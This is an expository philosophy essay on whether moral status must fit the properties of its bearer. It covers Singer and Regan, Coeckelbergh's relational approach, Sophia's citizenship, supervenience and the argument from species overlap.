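# Must moral status fit the properties of its bearer? The fit requirement and the mirror-of-nature view

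## Moral status and the properties it is said to rest on

A thing has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that people can wrong it. Many philosophers use "moral standing" to mean the same thing. The idea comes up in arguments about abortion, farming and experiments on animals, patients who will never regain consciousness, and species and ecosystems. Most philosophers who take up such cases look to the properties of the being itself, such as whether it can feel pain, plan for the future, or reason. In doing so, they assume the fit requirement, which holds that it is rational to ascribe moral status to a thing only if the status suits that thing's properties. Philosophers disagree about whether this requirement is true and, if it is, how much it commits anyone to.

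### Status and ascription

A visitor can do wrong by breaking a farmer's vase or by kicking the farmer's pig, but Delon (2015) points out in *Against Moral Intrinsicalism* that the two wrongs differ. Breaking the vase harms the farmer, while kicking the pig harms the pig and perhaps the farmer as well. The pig has moral status, and the vase, however expensive, does not.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status* defines moral status in much the same way, as counting morally, if only a little, for one's own sake. Another version of the entry adds that others can wrong the entity and owe it better treatment. This excludes some things that the shorter definition might let in, such as the Mona Lisa. People have a reason not to slash it that need not depend on anyone's enjoyment of it, but they don't owe the painting anything. Delon takes the point from Frances Kamm,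 who distinguishes things that count in their own right, such as a painting, from things for whose sake someone can act, such as a bird.

There can be good reasons to treat a thing well even if it has no moral status. Kant thought that people should avoid cruelty to animals because it might lead them to mistreat humans. This is a reason to be kind to a dog for the sake of humans, so it gives the dog no status. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also distinguishes status from special obligations. A father has at least two reasons not to kill his daughter. Her moral status gives him a reason that binds every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian, and being her father gives him another that binds only him. It may be worse for him to kill her than to kill a stranger's child, even if the two children have the same status.

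To make an ascription of moral status is to judge or treat a thing as having a certain moral status. A mother ascribes status to the cat if she tells her son to stop pulling its tail because it hurts the cat, but not if she tells him to stop only because the neighbours are watching. People ascribe status all the time without using the word, and they differ over which animals have it. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (2021), most people ascribe some status to other primates, many to other mammals, some to birds, reptiles and fish, and a few to insects, spiders and crustaceans.

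In ordinary speech, the moral status a thing has can differ from the status people ascribe to it. Slave-owning societies commonly assumed that the people they enslaved had a lesser moral status. According to *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status*, such societies ought to have treated all ordinary adults as equals because all ordinary adults are in fact equal in status. Hardly anyone would reject that verdict. But the words "in fact" suggest that slave-owners could be wrong about moral status even if everyone around them agreed with them.

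### Intrinsic and relational properties

A thing has an intrinsic property regardless of its relations to other things, while a relational property depends on those relations. A dog's capacity to feel pain is intrinsic, while being someone's pet or child is relational. Delon opens with mice, whose treatment shows how much the difference can matter in practice. People name pet mice and treat them as companions. They handle laboratory mice carefully but in batches, and those mice then suffer and die in experiments. They kill the mice in the kitchen. All these mice may have much the same capacities, but they stand in different relations to the humans around them.

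It is not always obvious which properties are relational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts species membership as relational because it consists in belonging to a kind, although being human sounds like an inner fact about a person. Capacities that can only be exercised with a partner look relational but arguably are not, since a squash player alone on an island keeps her capacity to play squash even though she cannot use it there.

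Philosophers have proposed both intrinsic and relational properties as the basis of moral status. According to Delon, Jeff McMahan holds that only intrinsic properties confer moral status, because only they give reasons to every agent alike. Eva Kittay holds that being someone's child is enough for full moral status. Mary Anne Warren accepts several criteria together and welcomes "both intrinsic and relational properties" in a passage that Warnock quotes in a review of Warren's book *Moral Status*.

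It is easy to slide from "matters for its own sake" to "matters because of its intrinsic properties", and the two are different claims. "For its own sake" tells us whose good is in question. "Intrinsic" tells us what sort of property is supposed to explain why that good counts. Someone can hold without contradiction that a child matters for her own sake and that part of the explanation is that she is somebody's daughter. (McMahan would say that this is false. It isn't confused.)

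### The properties approach

Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher of technology, gave the name "properties approach" to the usual way of deciding who has moral status, in his book *Growing Moral Relations* (2012). Writing later with David Gunkel, a philosopher who has worked for years on the standing of machines, he set it out again as a syllogism. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, give it three lines, which come to this:

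1. Having property P is sufficient for having moral status S.
2. Entity E has property P.
3. So entity E has moral status S.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first two lines has to accept the third. The first line is a moral principle connecting a property to a status, and measuring E cannot establish it. The second is a factual claim, which physiologists or people who study animal behaviour may be able to help assess.

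If P is sufficient for S, then everything with P has S, but nothing follows about things without P, which might have S for some other reason. To conclude that a stone lacks moral status, one needs the further premise that P is necessary for it. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh describe the procedure as a way of telling whether an entity has a claim to moral status or is a mere thing. Without the further premise, the three lines can establish that an entity has such a claim but not that it is a mere thing.

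Jac Swart, of the University of Groningen, reviewed Coeckelbergh's book and set the reasoning out with one more step, for which he used his dog. In Swart (2013), in *Mark Coeckelbergh*, property P is sentience, the capacity to feel, and status S is a right to care. The argument then runs:

1. Whatever is sentient has a right to care.
2. All mammals are sentient.
3. Bobby the dog is a mammal.
4. So Bobby has a right to care.

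The added step is about the class to which the entity belongs. The argument needs this step because nobody in the example examines Bobby's mind. Swart can see that Bobby is a mammal, and infers Bobby's sentience from a generalisation about mammals. In this argument, then, being a mammal is evidence of sentience, and sentience alone confers moral status. On other views, species membership itself confers status, so the argument would name the class in its first line and might not mention sentience at all.

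The class step also has a problem, because the generalisation in line 2 has to hold for every mammal and, as Swart phrases it, does not. An infant born without the higher brain is a mammal, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists such infants among the humans who are incapable of consciousness. The exception hardly matters for Bobby, since we can leave out the generalisation about mammals and look instead at how he behaves when somebody treads on his paw.

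### Singer and Regan: different properties, one form of reasoning

The best-known disagreement about P is between two philosophers who both wanted to change how people treat animals. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, thinks the right act is the one with the best overall balance of satisfied and frustrated interests. In *All Animals Are Equal* (Singer 1986), he argues that the property that counts is sentience, the capacity to suffer or to enjoy things, because a being without it has no interests. A schoolboy who kicks a stone along the road does nothing against its interests, since nothing he does can affect its welfare, but a mouse has an interest in not being tormented because it will suffer if it is. Singer concludes that sentience is the only defensible boundary of concern. He thinks it would be arbitrary to draw the line at intelligence, and asks why someone who did so should not choose skin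 colour instead.

Singer also writes that concern for others should not depend on their nature or abilities. This is consistent with the properties approach, because sentience still determines which beings are owed equal concern. He means that if a being can suffer, its suffering counts equally with the like suffering of any other being, regardless of intelligence. Abilities still affect what equal concern requires; equal concern for a pig, for example, does not require giving it a vote, which it could not use. *Speciesism and the Idea of Equality* restates the reasoning as a conditional: if the capacity to suffer is the reason for ascribing to humans a right to freedom from acute pain, then it seems that animals must have it too.

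Tom Regan bases moral status on a richer property, being a "subject-of-a-life". Regan (2004) summarises the idea in a preface added to *The Case for Animal Rights*, first published in the 1980s. A subject-of-a-life sees and hears, believes and desires, remembers and anticipates, plans and intends, and what happens to it matters to it. Raccoons, rabbits and people qualify, but amoebae do not, because they are not aware of the world. Every subject-of-a-life has what Regan calls inherent value, a worth that does not depend on how happy, talented or useful the individual is. An individual either has inherent value or lacks it, and all who have it have it equally. Having it gives an individual a right to respectful treatment.

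Regan also needed a class step, because he did not claim to know where to draw the line between animals that are subjects-of-a-life and animals that are not. He chose mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, and stipulated that "animal" in his book would mean these. He called the policy conservative because these mammals are above the line wherever one reasonably draws it. He later argued that birds are also subjects-of-a-life and that fish may be. The word "normal" excludes the exceptions that are a problem for line 2 of the Bobby argument.

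Singer and Regan also disagree about what having status (S) means. For Singer, it means that one's interests are counted at full weight. For Regan, it means that nobody may justify intentionally harming one subject by adding up the benefits to others, a restriction that utilitarianism does not contain. A smaller difference is that Singer offers sentience as both necessary and sufficient for status, so that where there is no sentience "there is nothing to be taken into account", while Regan offers his criterion only as sufficient. A creature that feels pain but has no memory, beliefs or expectations therefore has status by Singer's test, while Regan's leaves the question open.

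None of this changes the form of the reasoning. Coeckelbergh (2013) observes in *The Moral Standing of Machines* that Singer and Regan, despite their different moral theories, both assume that we find out whether an entity has moral standing by investigating whether it has the relevant property. The same three-line argument works for either of them, with sentience or being a subject-of-a-life as P and with S adjusted accordingly. Coeckelbergh thinks Western societies reasoned this way when they came to recognise the standing of slaves, of women and, in part, of some animals.

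### Why properties at all?

Singer and Regan disagree about which properties count. People who agree on that can still disagree about whether a particular being has them. For example, two people might both think that sentience matters but disagree about whether crabs are sentient. Sebo (2022) separates these questions in *Moral Circle Explosion*. He reasons that if sentience is sufficient for moral standing, if many beings might be sentient, and if people should err on the side of caution when in doubt, then they should treat many beings as having at least some standing. The first condition is about which property counts, the second is about uncertainty over which beings have it, and the third is a rule for acting under that uncertainty. The conclusion is therefore about how to treat these beings and leaves open what status they have. Doubts about whether anyone can know such properties are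 among the main complaints that Coeckelbergh and Gunkel bring against the properties approach. But someone who answered all of those doubts would still have to explain why moral status should depend on the properties of its bearer at all, which is the question at issue in the dispute over the fit requirement.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys the proposed grounds of moral status and notes that, for most of them, the literature does not address why they should confer status. The existing answers come from broader theories of what morality is. Many utilitarians hold that morality is about protecting and promoting interests, so the capacity to have interests must matter. Some Kantians argue that anyone who rationally values anything must presuppose the supreme value of their own rational capacities, and so must recognise it in other rational beings. Contractualists derive morality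 from an agreement that rational agents would make under suitable conditions, so they explain full moral status by the capacity to make and keep such an agreement.

Each of these explains why one favoured property matters, given the theory. Someone could accept the utilitarian explanation of why sentience matters and still not know whether every rational ascription of moral status needs such an explanation, or what an ascription without one would lack.

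Some definitions make moral status seem to depend automatically on the properties of its bearer. *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* quotes David DeGrazia's definition, under which "X has moral status" means that moral agents have obligations regarding X, X has interests, and the obligations are based at least partly on those interests. Under this definition, nothing without interests can have moral status, whatever anyone decides. But someone who ascribes moral status to a mountain will probably reply that she is using the term more broadly, and the definition gives her no reason to stop using it that way.

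Singer comes closer to giving a reason when he objects to philosophers who credit all human beings, and only human beings, with an "intrinsic dignity". In his view, the phrase only pushes the question back a step, because any satisfactory defence of the claim would have to refer to some relevant capacity or characteristic that all humans have and no other beings do. He treats an ascription of dignity that lacks such a basis as unsupported, however sincere or widely shared it is. His objection has force only if moral status must fit something about its bearer.

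## The argument that a moral status must fit its bearer

Anyone who agrees with Singer's objection to "intrinsic dignity" has accepted part of a longer argument. That argument ends in the mirror view, the claim that a correct ascription represents a moral fact that holds independently of the people who ascribe. It runs:

1. It is rational to give a thing a certain moral status only if there is a reason to give it that status and not another.
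2. The reason must be a relation between the thing's properties and the status.
3. The thing's properties are what they are, whoever does the ascribing.
4. So a status is correct only if it fits those properties.
5. So a correct ascription mirrors a fact about the thing.

This argument is a reconstruction that arranges several assumptions philosophers tend to make separately. The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock comes close to stating the first two lines. Mikel Burley quotes him as saying that the "rational procedure" in considering how to treat animals is to determine their moral status by whether they have the morally relevant properties. Coeckelbergh opposes most of the argument. In his summary of *Growing Moral Relations*, he writes that the book questions "individualist and objectivist assumptions" about moral status. The second line is individualist if "properties" means intrinsic properties,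 and the last line is objectivist on any reading.

### Why someone might accept each step

The demand for a reason follows from the definition of moral status. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a thing's moral status consists of moral reasons or requirements to treat it in certain ways for its own sake. So someone who thinks that pigeons have moral status thinks there are such reasons to treat pigeons well, and those reasons should not apply equally to a park bench. She may not be able to state them. A toddler who is gentle with a pigeon has probably never wondered why, but there may still be a good reason to be gentle. Emmanuel Levinas, as Coeckelbergh presents him, comes closest to denying this first step, because he holds that the "face" of another person calls for a response before anyone has examined what the other is.

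The second step rules out reasons of the wrong kind. Suppose someone offers a farmer a thousand pounds to believe that his tractor can be wronged. The farmer now has a reason to try to believe it, but the payment isn't evidence that it's true. For that, he would have to find out something about the tractor. Swart makes a similar point by asking how we could distinguish morally between keeping tamed lions and keeping domesticated dogs in a circus without looking at properties that come from the animals' biological constitution.

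One harder case than the tractor is a hospital that treats every patient as having full moral status because its managers don't trust the staff to sort patients into grades. The policy seems rational, and the reason for it is a fact about the staff. A defender of the second step can reply that the managers have a reason to treat all patients *as if* they had full status, which leaves open what status each patient has. I think most people would accept that reply for the hospital, but it narrows the second step to judgements about what status a thing has, so the step no longer applies to every decision to grant one.

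Coeckelbergh denies the second step. He argues that moral status emerges through relations between entities, and that defining an animal's standing apart from those relations already wrongs it. His objection goes beyond adding relational properties, such as an animal's place in a household or an ecosystem, to the properties that count. He warns that replacing properties with relations would produce another "moral metaphysics" with the same problems, and he wants philosophers to study instead the relation between the thing and the people who ascribe status to it.

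The third step is easiest to accept for a property like pain. A mouse in pain stays in pain even if the laboratory technician decides that mice feel nothing. Many relational properties are also independent of what anyone thinks. The Prindle Institute, a centre for ethics, gives the example of weight. A person has the same mass on the moon as on Earth but weighs much less. Her weight doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it. Other relational properties do depend on attitudes. A mouse is a cherished pet only if somebody cherishes it, and if that person is also the one ascribing the status, the third step fails for that property. Coeckelbergh's objection is more general, since he holds that things always appear to us in ways that depend on our language, culture and history.

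The fourth step moves from what it is *rational* to ascribe to what it is *correct* to ascribe, and these can differ. In *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, John Danaher discusses philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that look and act exactly like humans but have no conscious experience. He assumes for the sake of argument that nothing without consciousness has moral status, and concludes that we should still treat a zombie like any ordinary human, because its behaviour gives us no reason to think it differs from one. On that assumption, it would be rational to ascribe full status to the zombie even though the status would not fit. The fourth step therefore follows from the first three only if we add that the reason for ascribing a status must be good enough for someone who knows all the relevant facts about the thing.

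Coeckelbergh denies that a thing has one correct moral status, although he allows that some ways of seeing it are better than others. He also objects that believing in one correct status makes every other response look irrational. His examples are people who stroke and talk to Paro, a care robot that looks like a baby seal, and people who take care not to let Pleo, a robotic dinosaur, fall. These people usually know that the robot is a machine. However, the fourth step may not imply that their responses are irrational. Someone can enjoy stroking Paro, or find it hard not to, without thinking that she would wrong the robot by leaving it in a cupboard. The fourth step implies that she is mistaken only in the case where she does think this and Paro lacks the properties that would make it true.

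In the fifth step, an ascription that is correct only when it suits facts that hold whoever is ascribing seems to work like a report of those facts, as a thermometer reading does. This step relies on the picture of knowledge as a mirror, which the American pragmatist Richard Rorty rejects. But there is a problem even for someone who accepts the picture, because the facts have changed between the third step and the fifth. A mouse's pain is a fact about the mouse, whoever is watching. The claim that its pain counts morally for its own sake goes further, and the earlier steps do not show that this is equally independent of everyone's judgement. It may be, but someone who thinks so needs an argument for moral realism, the position that moral sentences state facts that do not depend on what anyone thinks or agrees.

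### Reason, reckoning and ratio

One might try to derive the second step from the word "rational". Both "rational" and "ratio" come from the Latin *ratio*, which could mean a reckoning (such as a merchant's accounts), a reason, or the proportion between two quantities. A rational ascription would then be one that has a *ratio*. Since a ratio holds between two terms, these would have to be the thing and its status.

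This moves from one meaning of the word to another. Rain is a good reason to take an umbrella, but there is no proportion between the rain and the umbrella. Someone's promise to feed the neighbour's cat is a good reason for her to feed it, and again there is nothing to measure on either side. A reason does relate two things, but only in that it is a reason *for* something, which doesn't establish that the reason must be a property of the one who receives the status.

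A mathematical ratio also has stricter requirements than a reason. Euclid defined a ratio as a relation in size between two magnitudes of the same kind. The ratio of six metres to three metres is two to one, but six metres and three hours have no ratio. A capacity for pain and a right to care are not magnitudes of the same kind, so a status and the property it is based on cannot form a ratio in Euclid's sense.

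Aristotle's account of fair shares suggests a way round this, because he compares four terms instead of two. One person's share should stand to another's as the first person's merit stands to the second's. Applied to moral status, with P for the amount of the relevant property and S for the amount of status, the requirement for two beings *a* and *b* would be:

S(*a*) / S(*b*) = P(*a*) / P(*b*)

Each side of the equation now compares quantities of the same kind. But the equation makes sense only if status and the property both come in amounts that can be compared as ratios. A being with half as much P would then have half as much S. Some philosophers might welcome this view, but they would need to argue for it. Singer doesn't commit himself to it merely by asking why humans alone should have dignity.

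### Four readings of "fit"

Much of the argument's appeal comes from the word "fit", which can stand for at least four requirements:

- Like cases alike: whoever ascribes a status to one thing must ascribe the same status to anything that is like it in every relevant respect.
- Dependence: a thing has its moral status because of its base properties, the non-moral properties on which the status is said to depend.
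- Proportion: the more a thing has of the relevant property, the higher its status.
- Correspondence: an ascription is correct only if it represents a moral fact that holds independently of those who ascribe.

Danaher relies on the first of these when he argues that if robots behave enough like animals to which we owe duties, we owe the robots equivalent duties. The requirement is hard to reject, partly because it is so easy to satisfy. Someone who ascribes moral status to nothing satisfies it, and so does a racist who regards skin colour as a relevant respect and applies his view without exception. We can't determine which respects are relevant from consistency alone.

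One can also demand consistency and deny dependence. Consider a tennis club whose committee votes on new members. It would be unfair to admit one applicant and turn away another with the same record, so like cases should be treated alike. But what makes someone a member is the committee's vote. A brilliant player who has never applied isn't a member, however good her backhand. In the same way, someone could believe that moral status comes from a community's agreement and still criticise a community that extends it to dogs and withholds it, for no reason, from pigs. (Philosophers usually state dependence with the help of supervenience, the principle that two things cannot differ in moral status unless they differ in some base property. The club example concerns what *makes* someone a member, which is a further question.)

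Moral status can depend on a property without being proportional to it. In many countries, citizens must reach a certain age to vote, but a sixty-year-old doesn't get more votes than a thirty-year-old. Similarly, on Regan's view, a subject-of-a-life with richer memories or cleverer plans does not have more inherent value. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* lists whether status comes in degrees and which property grounds it as separate questions. Lovering, in a critique of Warren, likewise asks both how she decides which properties are relevant and how she decides to what degree a thing can have moral status.

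Someone can accept proportion and reject correspondence, as people already do with fines. Some countries set fines in proportion to income, so a richer driver pays more for the same speeding offence. The fine fits the driver's income, and a clerk can calculate it wrongly. Yet nobody thinks that the driver's income already implied a particular fine before legislators chose the scheme. A legislator could take the same attitude to moral status. She might want stronger protection for animals with more complex minds, and regard this as a policy that people should adopt together, without believing that there was already a ranking of animals to discover.

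The four readings do not form a series in which each includes all the earlier ones. Someone can accept correspondence without proportion, for instance by thinking it a plain moral fact that all subjects-of-a-life are equal. But the examples show where the five-step argument is weak. The demand for a reason supports treating like cases alike, and with the second step it supports dependence, at least for judgements about what status a thing has. But the argument concludes in favour of correspondence, and someone could grant all the support for dependence and still reject correspondence.

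### The dress and the body

According to the fit requirement, it is rational to ascribe a moral status to something if the status fits its physical reality, as a dress fits a body. Like a dress, a status can be too small or too large. Slave-owning societies gave the people they enslaved a status far too small for them, while someone who gave a teddy bear the full protection due to a person would be giving it a status too large. On his blog, Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), Danaher describes the same two errors: people may mistreat something that deserves moral concern, or they may impose burdensome duties on themselves for nothing.

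A status that is too small harms its bearer, while one that is too large mainly harms those who take on needless duties, or others whom they neglect as a result. A status can also fit badly for reasons unrelated to size. An octopus may matter no less than a parrot and still need different rights. A right to the company of its own kind, for example, might do a parrot a great deal of good but be useless to an octopus, which mostly lives alone.

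The image assumes that the body has a definite shape before anyone dresses it, and that someone could in principle see it undressed. Coeckelbergh doubts both assumptions. He complains that moral philosophy has "stripped away the phenomena" to reveal whether a slave, a woman or an animal had the relevant property. He compares the moral philosopher to a scientist who forces nature to reveal herself, in a passage that Swart quotes from *Growing Moral Relations*. Gunkel (2013), in a favourable review of the book, explains that Coeckelbergh focuses on what appears in social life and leaves aside the features people assume lie "behind" or "underneath" it. On this view, what matters morally is "not what the entity in question is, but how the entity appears".

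If moral status depended only on how a thing appears to people, it would be hard to explain what was wrong with slavery, since enslaved people appeared to many of their owners as property. Coeckelbergh does say that some constructions of a thing's status are better than others, and he wants people to look critically at how their own society constructs slaves, women, animals and machines. If status is like a dress that must fit its wearer, we can readily say that slavery was wrong because the status didn't fit the people given it, but anyone who gives up that image needs another explanation.

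Coeckelbergh has a better case against the clothing image's assumption that a status leaves its bearer unchanged. A tight shoe, worn for long enough, changes the foot. Similarly, a society that regards a group as incapable of learning may keep the group's children out of school and later cite their illiteracy as proof. The status has then altered some of the properties that were supposed to justify it. The children could still have learned to read, and a defender of the fit requirement will say that this capacity is the relevant property. But finding a property that the status didn't produce takes some care, and the clothing image makes the task look easier than it is.

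The image of fitted clothing also gives little support to the mirror view. Several quite different dresses can fit the same body, and none of them is a picture of it. If moral status were a fact about its bearer before anyone ascribed it, it would be more like skin than clothing, because the bearer would already have it.

### Sophia's citizenship

Saudi Arabia granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot from Hanson Robotics, at the Future Investment Initiative Conference in Riyadh on 25 October 2017. Sophia has a human-like face and voice, and motors that let it smile, smirk and raise its eyebrows. According to Danaher, many people saw the grant of citizenship as a marketing stunt, and it drew much criticism online. Joanna Bryson, who works on the ethics of AI, called it insulting because the Saudi government did not recognise the full rights of many human beings, particularly women and migrant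 workers. Others argued that Sophia's abilities did not rationally justify it. In January 2018 Sarah Porter, the founder of the World AI Summit, joked that she was putting her smartphone in a dress, naming it Isobel and teaching it to walk, and asked for coverage on the big technology news channels too.

Bryson and Porter make different complaints. Bryson objects that the government gave a machine something it withheld from people with a far better claim to it. She could press this complaint even against someone who thought the robot harmless and the ceremony silly. Porter's joke is about the robot itself, and implies that Sophia is much like a phone in a dress, which is still a phone.

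In the image of fit, the dress stands for moral status, whereas in Porter's joke it stands for a human-like appearance, which, like a face or voice, tempts people to grant a status. So someone can agree with Porter that a costume doesn't change what is underneath and still have to decide what would make a high moral status fit a robot.

Danaher takes comments like Porter's to suggest that outward performance can never be enough for moral status, and he disagrees. On his view, which he calls ethical behaviourism, a robot that consistently behaves much like a being with significant moral status should receive the same status. This is compatible with the fit requirement, because Danaher allows that sentience may be what ultimately grounds our duties to humans and animals. He claims that behaviour gives us sufficient grounds for *believing* that a thing is sentient, because we have no other evidence,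 even about each other. His view does not support giving moral status to the smartphone in a dress, which does not consistently behave like a person. Sophia's conversation and movement were also limited when he wrote, and he says explicitly that he is not arguing that current robots have moral status.

Citizenship is a legal status, which Danaher distinguishes from moral status. He writes that even if Sophia had significant moral status, this alone would not require anyone to grant it citizenship. This difference makes the example more useful for testing the argument, because a state can normally make someone a citizen by declaring it. Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*, holds that declarations of this sort create all institutional facts. Suppose the Saudi declaration was legally valid. Sophia then became a citizen, but the critics could still object, with good reason, that citizenship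 did not suit a machine with its abilities. They could do so without accusing anyone of misreporting a fact that existed before the ceremony. So, at least for this kind of status, one can require fit without accepting the mirror-of-nature view.

### What "physical" means here

The dress image compares moral status to something that fits a physical body, but the properties that philosophers usually propose, including Singer's and Regan's, are mental. Gunkel notes in his review that most of them are internal states, which nobody can observe directly from outside. If "physical" means measurable properties such as size and weight, hardly anyone thinks that moral status should fit a thing's physical properties, or that an elephant matters more than a child because it is heavier.

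The fit requirement does not depend on mental states being physical. A defender might answer that they are physical, since pain happens in a brain, and many philosophers agree. But a follower of Descartes who thought that humans have immaterial souls and that animals are machines could also insist that moral status must fit its bearer, meaning that it must fit the soul. Most people today would say he was wrong about which beings have minds, but he would not have misunderstood the idea of fit.

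Looking inside the skull would not help either. Danaher points out that neuroscientists can record brain activity directly but cannot record pleasure that way. They learn that a pattern of activity goes with pleasure by asking a person in the scanner what she is feeling. The recording is evidence of pleasure only because of such reports, so it cannot serve as an independent check on everything that people say and do.

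The argument works better with "non-moral" in place of "physical". The base properties can then include pain, memory, the capacity to plan and, for those who agree with Kittay, being someone's child. None of these need be visible, and some are not located in the thing's body. With this change, a person can accept the fit requirement without taking a position on how minds are related to brains, but she can no longer suggest that inspecting the body would settle a disputed case. With a crab, for example, she has to watch what it does when somebody lowers it towards a cooking pot, and infer from that whether it feels anything.

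## Same properties, same status: consistency and supervenience

If two crabs are alike in every morally relevant respect, it would be strange to say that people can wrong one and not the other. The consistency rule requires us to treat like cases alike, so two things can differ in moral status only if there is a relevant difference between them. James Rachels relies on this rule in *Do Animals Have a Right to Liberty?*. He argues that racial discrimination is unjustified unless black and white people differ in some way besides race that would justify it, and they don't. He assumes the same about species, so anyone who wants to grant a right to humans and deny it to other animals must name a relevant difference besides species.

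Supervenience is a related principle. One set of properties supervenes on another if, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) defines it, no two things can differ in the first without also differing in the second. To apply this to moral status, let B(x) stand for all of x's base properties and S(x) for its moral status. Then for any two possible things *x* and *y*:

If B(*x*) = B(*y*), then S(*x*) = S(*y*)

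People use the consistency rule to check their own and each other's ascriptions of moral status. Supervenience is about the status things have, so it applies even to crabs on the sea floor that nobody has ever considered, and to things that don't exist but could have.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* distinguishes a weak version of the principle from a strong one. In the formulas below, F is a moral status, G is a base property, and □ means "necessarily", that is, in every possible world (every complete way things could have been).

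Weak: □ ∀*x* [F*x* → ∃G (G*x* ∧ ∀*y* (G*y* → F*y*))]

Strong: □ ∀*x* [F*x* → ∃G (G*x* ∧ □ ∀*y* (G*y* → F*y*))]

Both versions require anything with status F to have some base property G such that everything with G also has F. In the weak version, "everything" covers only things in the same possible world. So sentience could confer status in our world while, in another world with the same animals feeling the same pains, only animals with shells had status. The second □ in the strong version rules this out. Many philosophers want the strong version because they cannot believe that the basic moral principles just happen to be what they are. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought we have to accept some accidents in the physical world but cannot accept unexplained variation in right and wrong.

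Supervenience is less demanding than the consistency rule in one respect, though, because it doesn't require the properties to be relevant. Suppose someone thought that only crabs with a scratch on the left claw had moral status. Any two crabs that differed in status would also differ in their scratches, so supervenience would hold. To reject this view, we need to know which properties matter, and supervenience doesn't settle that.

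Supervenience doesn't settle what explains what. Two squares cannot differ in area without differing in side length, or the reverse, so area and side length supervene on each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that supervenience is a pattern in how properties vary together and not an account of why they do. Dependence is the stronger claim that a crab has its status *because of* what it can feel.

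One can also accept the principle without accepting the mirror view. James Klagge distinguishes supervenience as a claim about moral properties from supervenience as a claim about judgements. The second claim is that anyone who judges two cases morally different while believing them alike in every base respect is making a mistake. A moral realist can say that at least one of the judgements is false, while someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can say that the person is misusing moral words or being unfair. Simon Blackburn even uses supervenience as a premise in an argument against moral realism.

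### Moral individualism and species overlap

The consistency rule has practical consequences only when combined with a view about which differences are relevant. Rachels combined it with what he called moral individualism, the view that how we may treat an individual depends on "his own particular characteristics" and not on the groups he belongs to (quoted in McMahan 2005, *Our Fellow Creatures*). For Rachels, a pig's sentience matters, but its membership in the group of sentient beings adds nothing.

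McMahan's own version allows for special obligations, such as a father's to his daughter. He calls the reasons behind them agent-relative, because they apply only to people in the relationship. Moral status gives agent-neutral reasons, which can apply to anyone. He thinks these come only from intrinsic properties.

McMahan separates two inferences that Rachels draws from moral individualism. The first is that if it is wrong to do something to a human because she has certain characteristics, it is also wrong to do it to an animal that has them. Hardly anyone objects to this. The second is that if it is permissible to do something to an animal because it lacks certain characteristics, then, other things being equal, it is permissible to do it to a human who lacks them. Most people reject this, but Rachels concluded that it is a mistake to give the life of an infant with Tay-Sachs disease, who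 will never have a biography, more respect than the life of a chimpanzee.

The argument behind this conclusion is usually called the argument from marginal cases. Bauer and Svolba, in *Justice at the Margins*, note that Oscar Horta prefers the name "species overlap", because "marginal" makes people think only of capacities and forget that relationships might matter. It goes as follows:

1. Some humans have mental capacities no higher than those of some animals.
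2. A difference in moral status needs a relevant difference between the beings.
3. Apart from mental capacities, there is no relevant difference between these humans and these animals.
4. So these humans and these animals have the same moral status.

If the argument is sound, a good deal of ordinary practice is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* gives the example of medical research. Most people accept harmful experiments on primates if the research might do enough for human health. But researchers may not enrol a cognitively disabled person in potentially harmful research unless she is likely to benefit, the risk is negligible and her legal representatives consent, even if she understands no more about the research than a monkey would.

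The conclusion leaves open whether to treat the animals better or the humans worse. McMahan thinks beliefs about animals need the larger revision, but he doesn't think raising the status of animals can resolve the whole inconsistency. If it is seriously wrong to kill infants born without the higher brain, the argument implies that it is also seriously wrong to kill an animal that could never be conscious, and McMahan finds this unacceptable.

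Eva Kittay, who has a cognitively disabled daughter, doubts that anyone can say with certainty that a particular human has only the capacities of an animal. McMahan answers that the brain develops gradually before and after birth, and that development can stop at any point, so it would be surprising if there were no such humans. He may be right and still be unable to identify one. People who spend a lot of time with someone who at first seemed unresponsive often report coming to recognise her moods and preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this might justify presuming that every human has full moral status, because wrongly denying it would be so terrible. That would be a good reason for a hospital to adopt the presumption, but it wouldn't show that the first line is false.

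Some philosophers are more confident that all humans are moral equals, and superior to other animals, than they are in any argument to the contrary. Benjamin Curtis and Simo Vehmas defend this position. It is not obviously unreasonable, since people often reject an argument because they are sure its conclusion is false, before they have found the faulty premise. But anyone who takes this position and accepts the consistency rule must believe that humans and other animals differ in some relevant way, even if nobody has yet identified the difference.

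### Belonging to a rational kind

Carl Cohen thinks the relevant difference is one of kind, so individual humans don't each need the capacity for moral judgement to have the status that humans have. In his view, a child who will never be able to reason has this status because she belongs to a kind of being that normally can. A rat does not belong to such a kind. Cohen's view doesn't have to favour humans, because a Martian who could not reason would have the same status if Martians normally could.

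McMahan replies that we wouldn't judge an individual by her kind if doing so made things worse for her. He imagines that the doctrine of original sin is true and that every human deserves Hell unless Jesus saves them. For some unknown reason, God has made one woman without original sin, and she has never heard of Jesus. If her kind determined what she deserved, she would deserve Hell. Most people would expect a just God to judge her by whether she herself was sinful.

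In another of his examples, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, scientists create chimpanzees with greatly enhanced minds, and these "Superchimps" come to outnumber the ordinary ones. Chimpanzees would then normally be very clever, so an ordinary chimpanzee would gain in status although nothing had happened to it. This doesn't violate supervenience, because the ordinary chimpanzee now stands in a different relation to the rest of its species, but that seems the wrong sort of difference. A defender of Cohen could say that what is normal for a species doesn't depend on what most of its members are like, but would then need to explain what it does depend on, and why it should affect the status of an individual who isn't normal in that way.

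Bauer and Svolba find something right in the idea that the child's bad luck sets her apart from the rat, but they don't think it solves the problem. Her bad luck would not make a painful experiment hurt her more. Benefiting from her misfortune might seem exploitative, but they argue that it would be exploitative only if she already had a right not to be used in that way, so her bad luck can't be what gives her the right.

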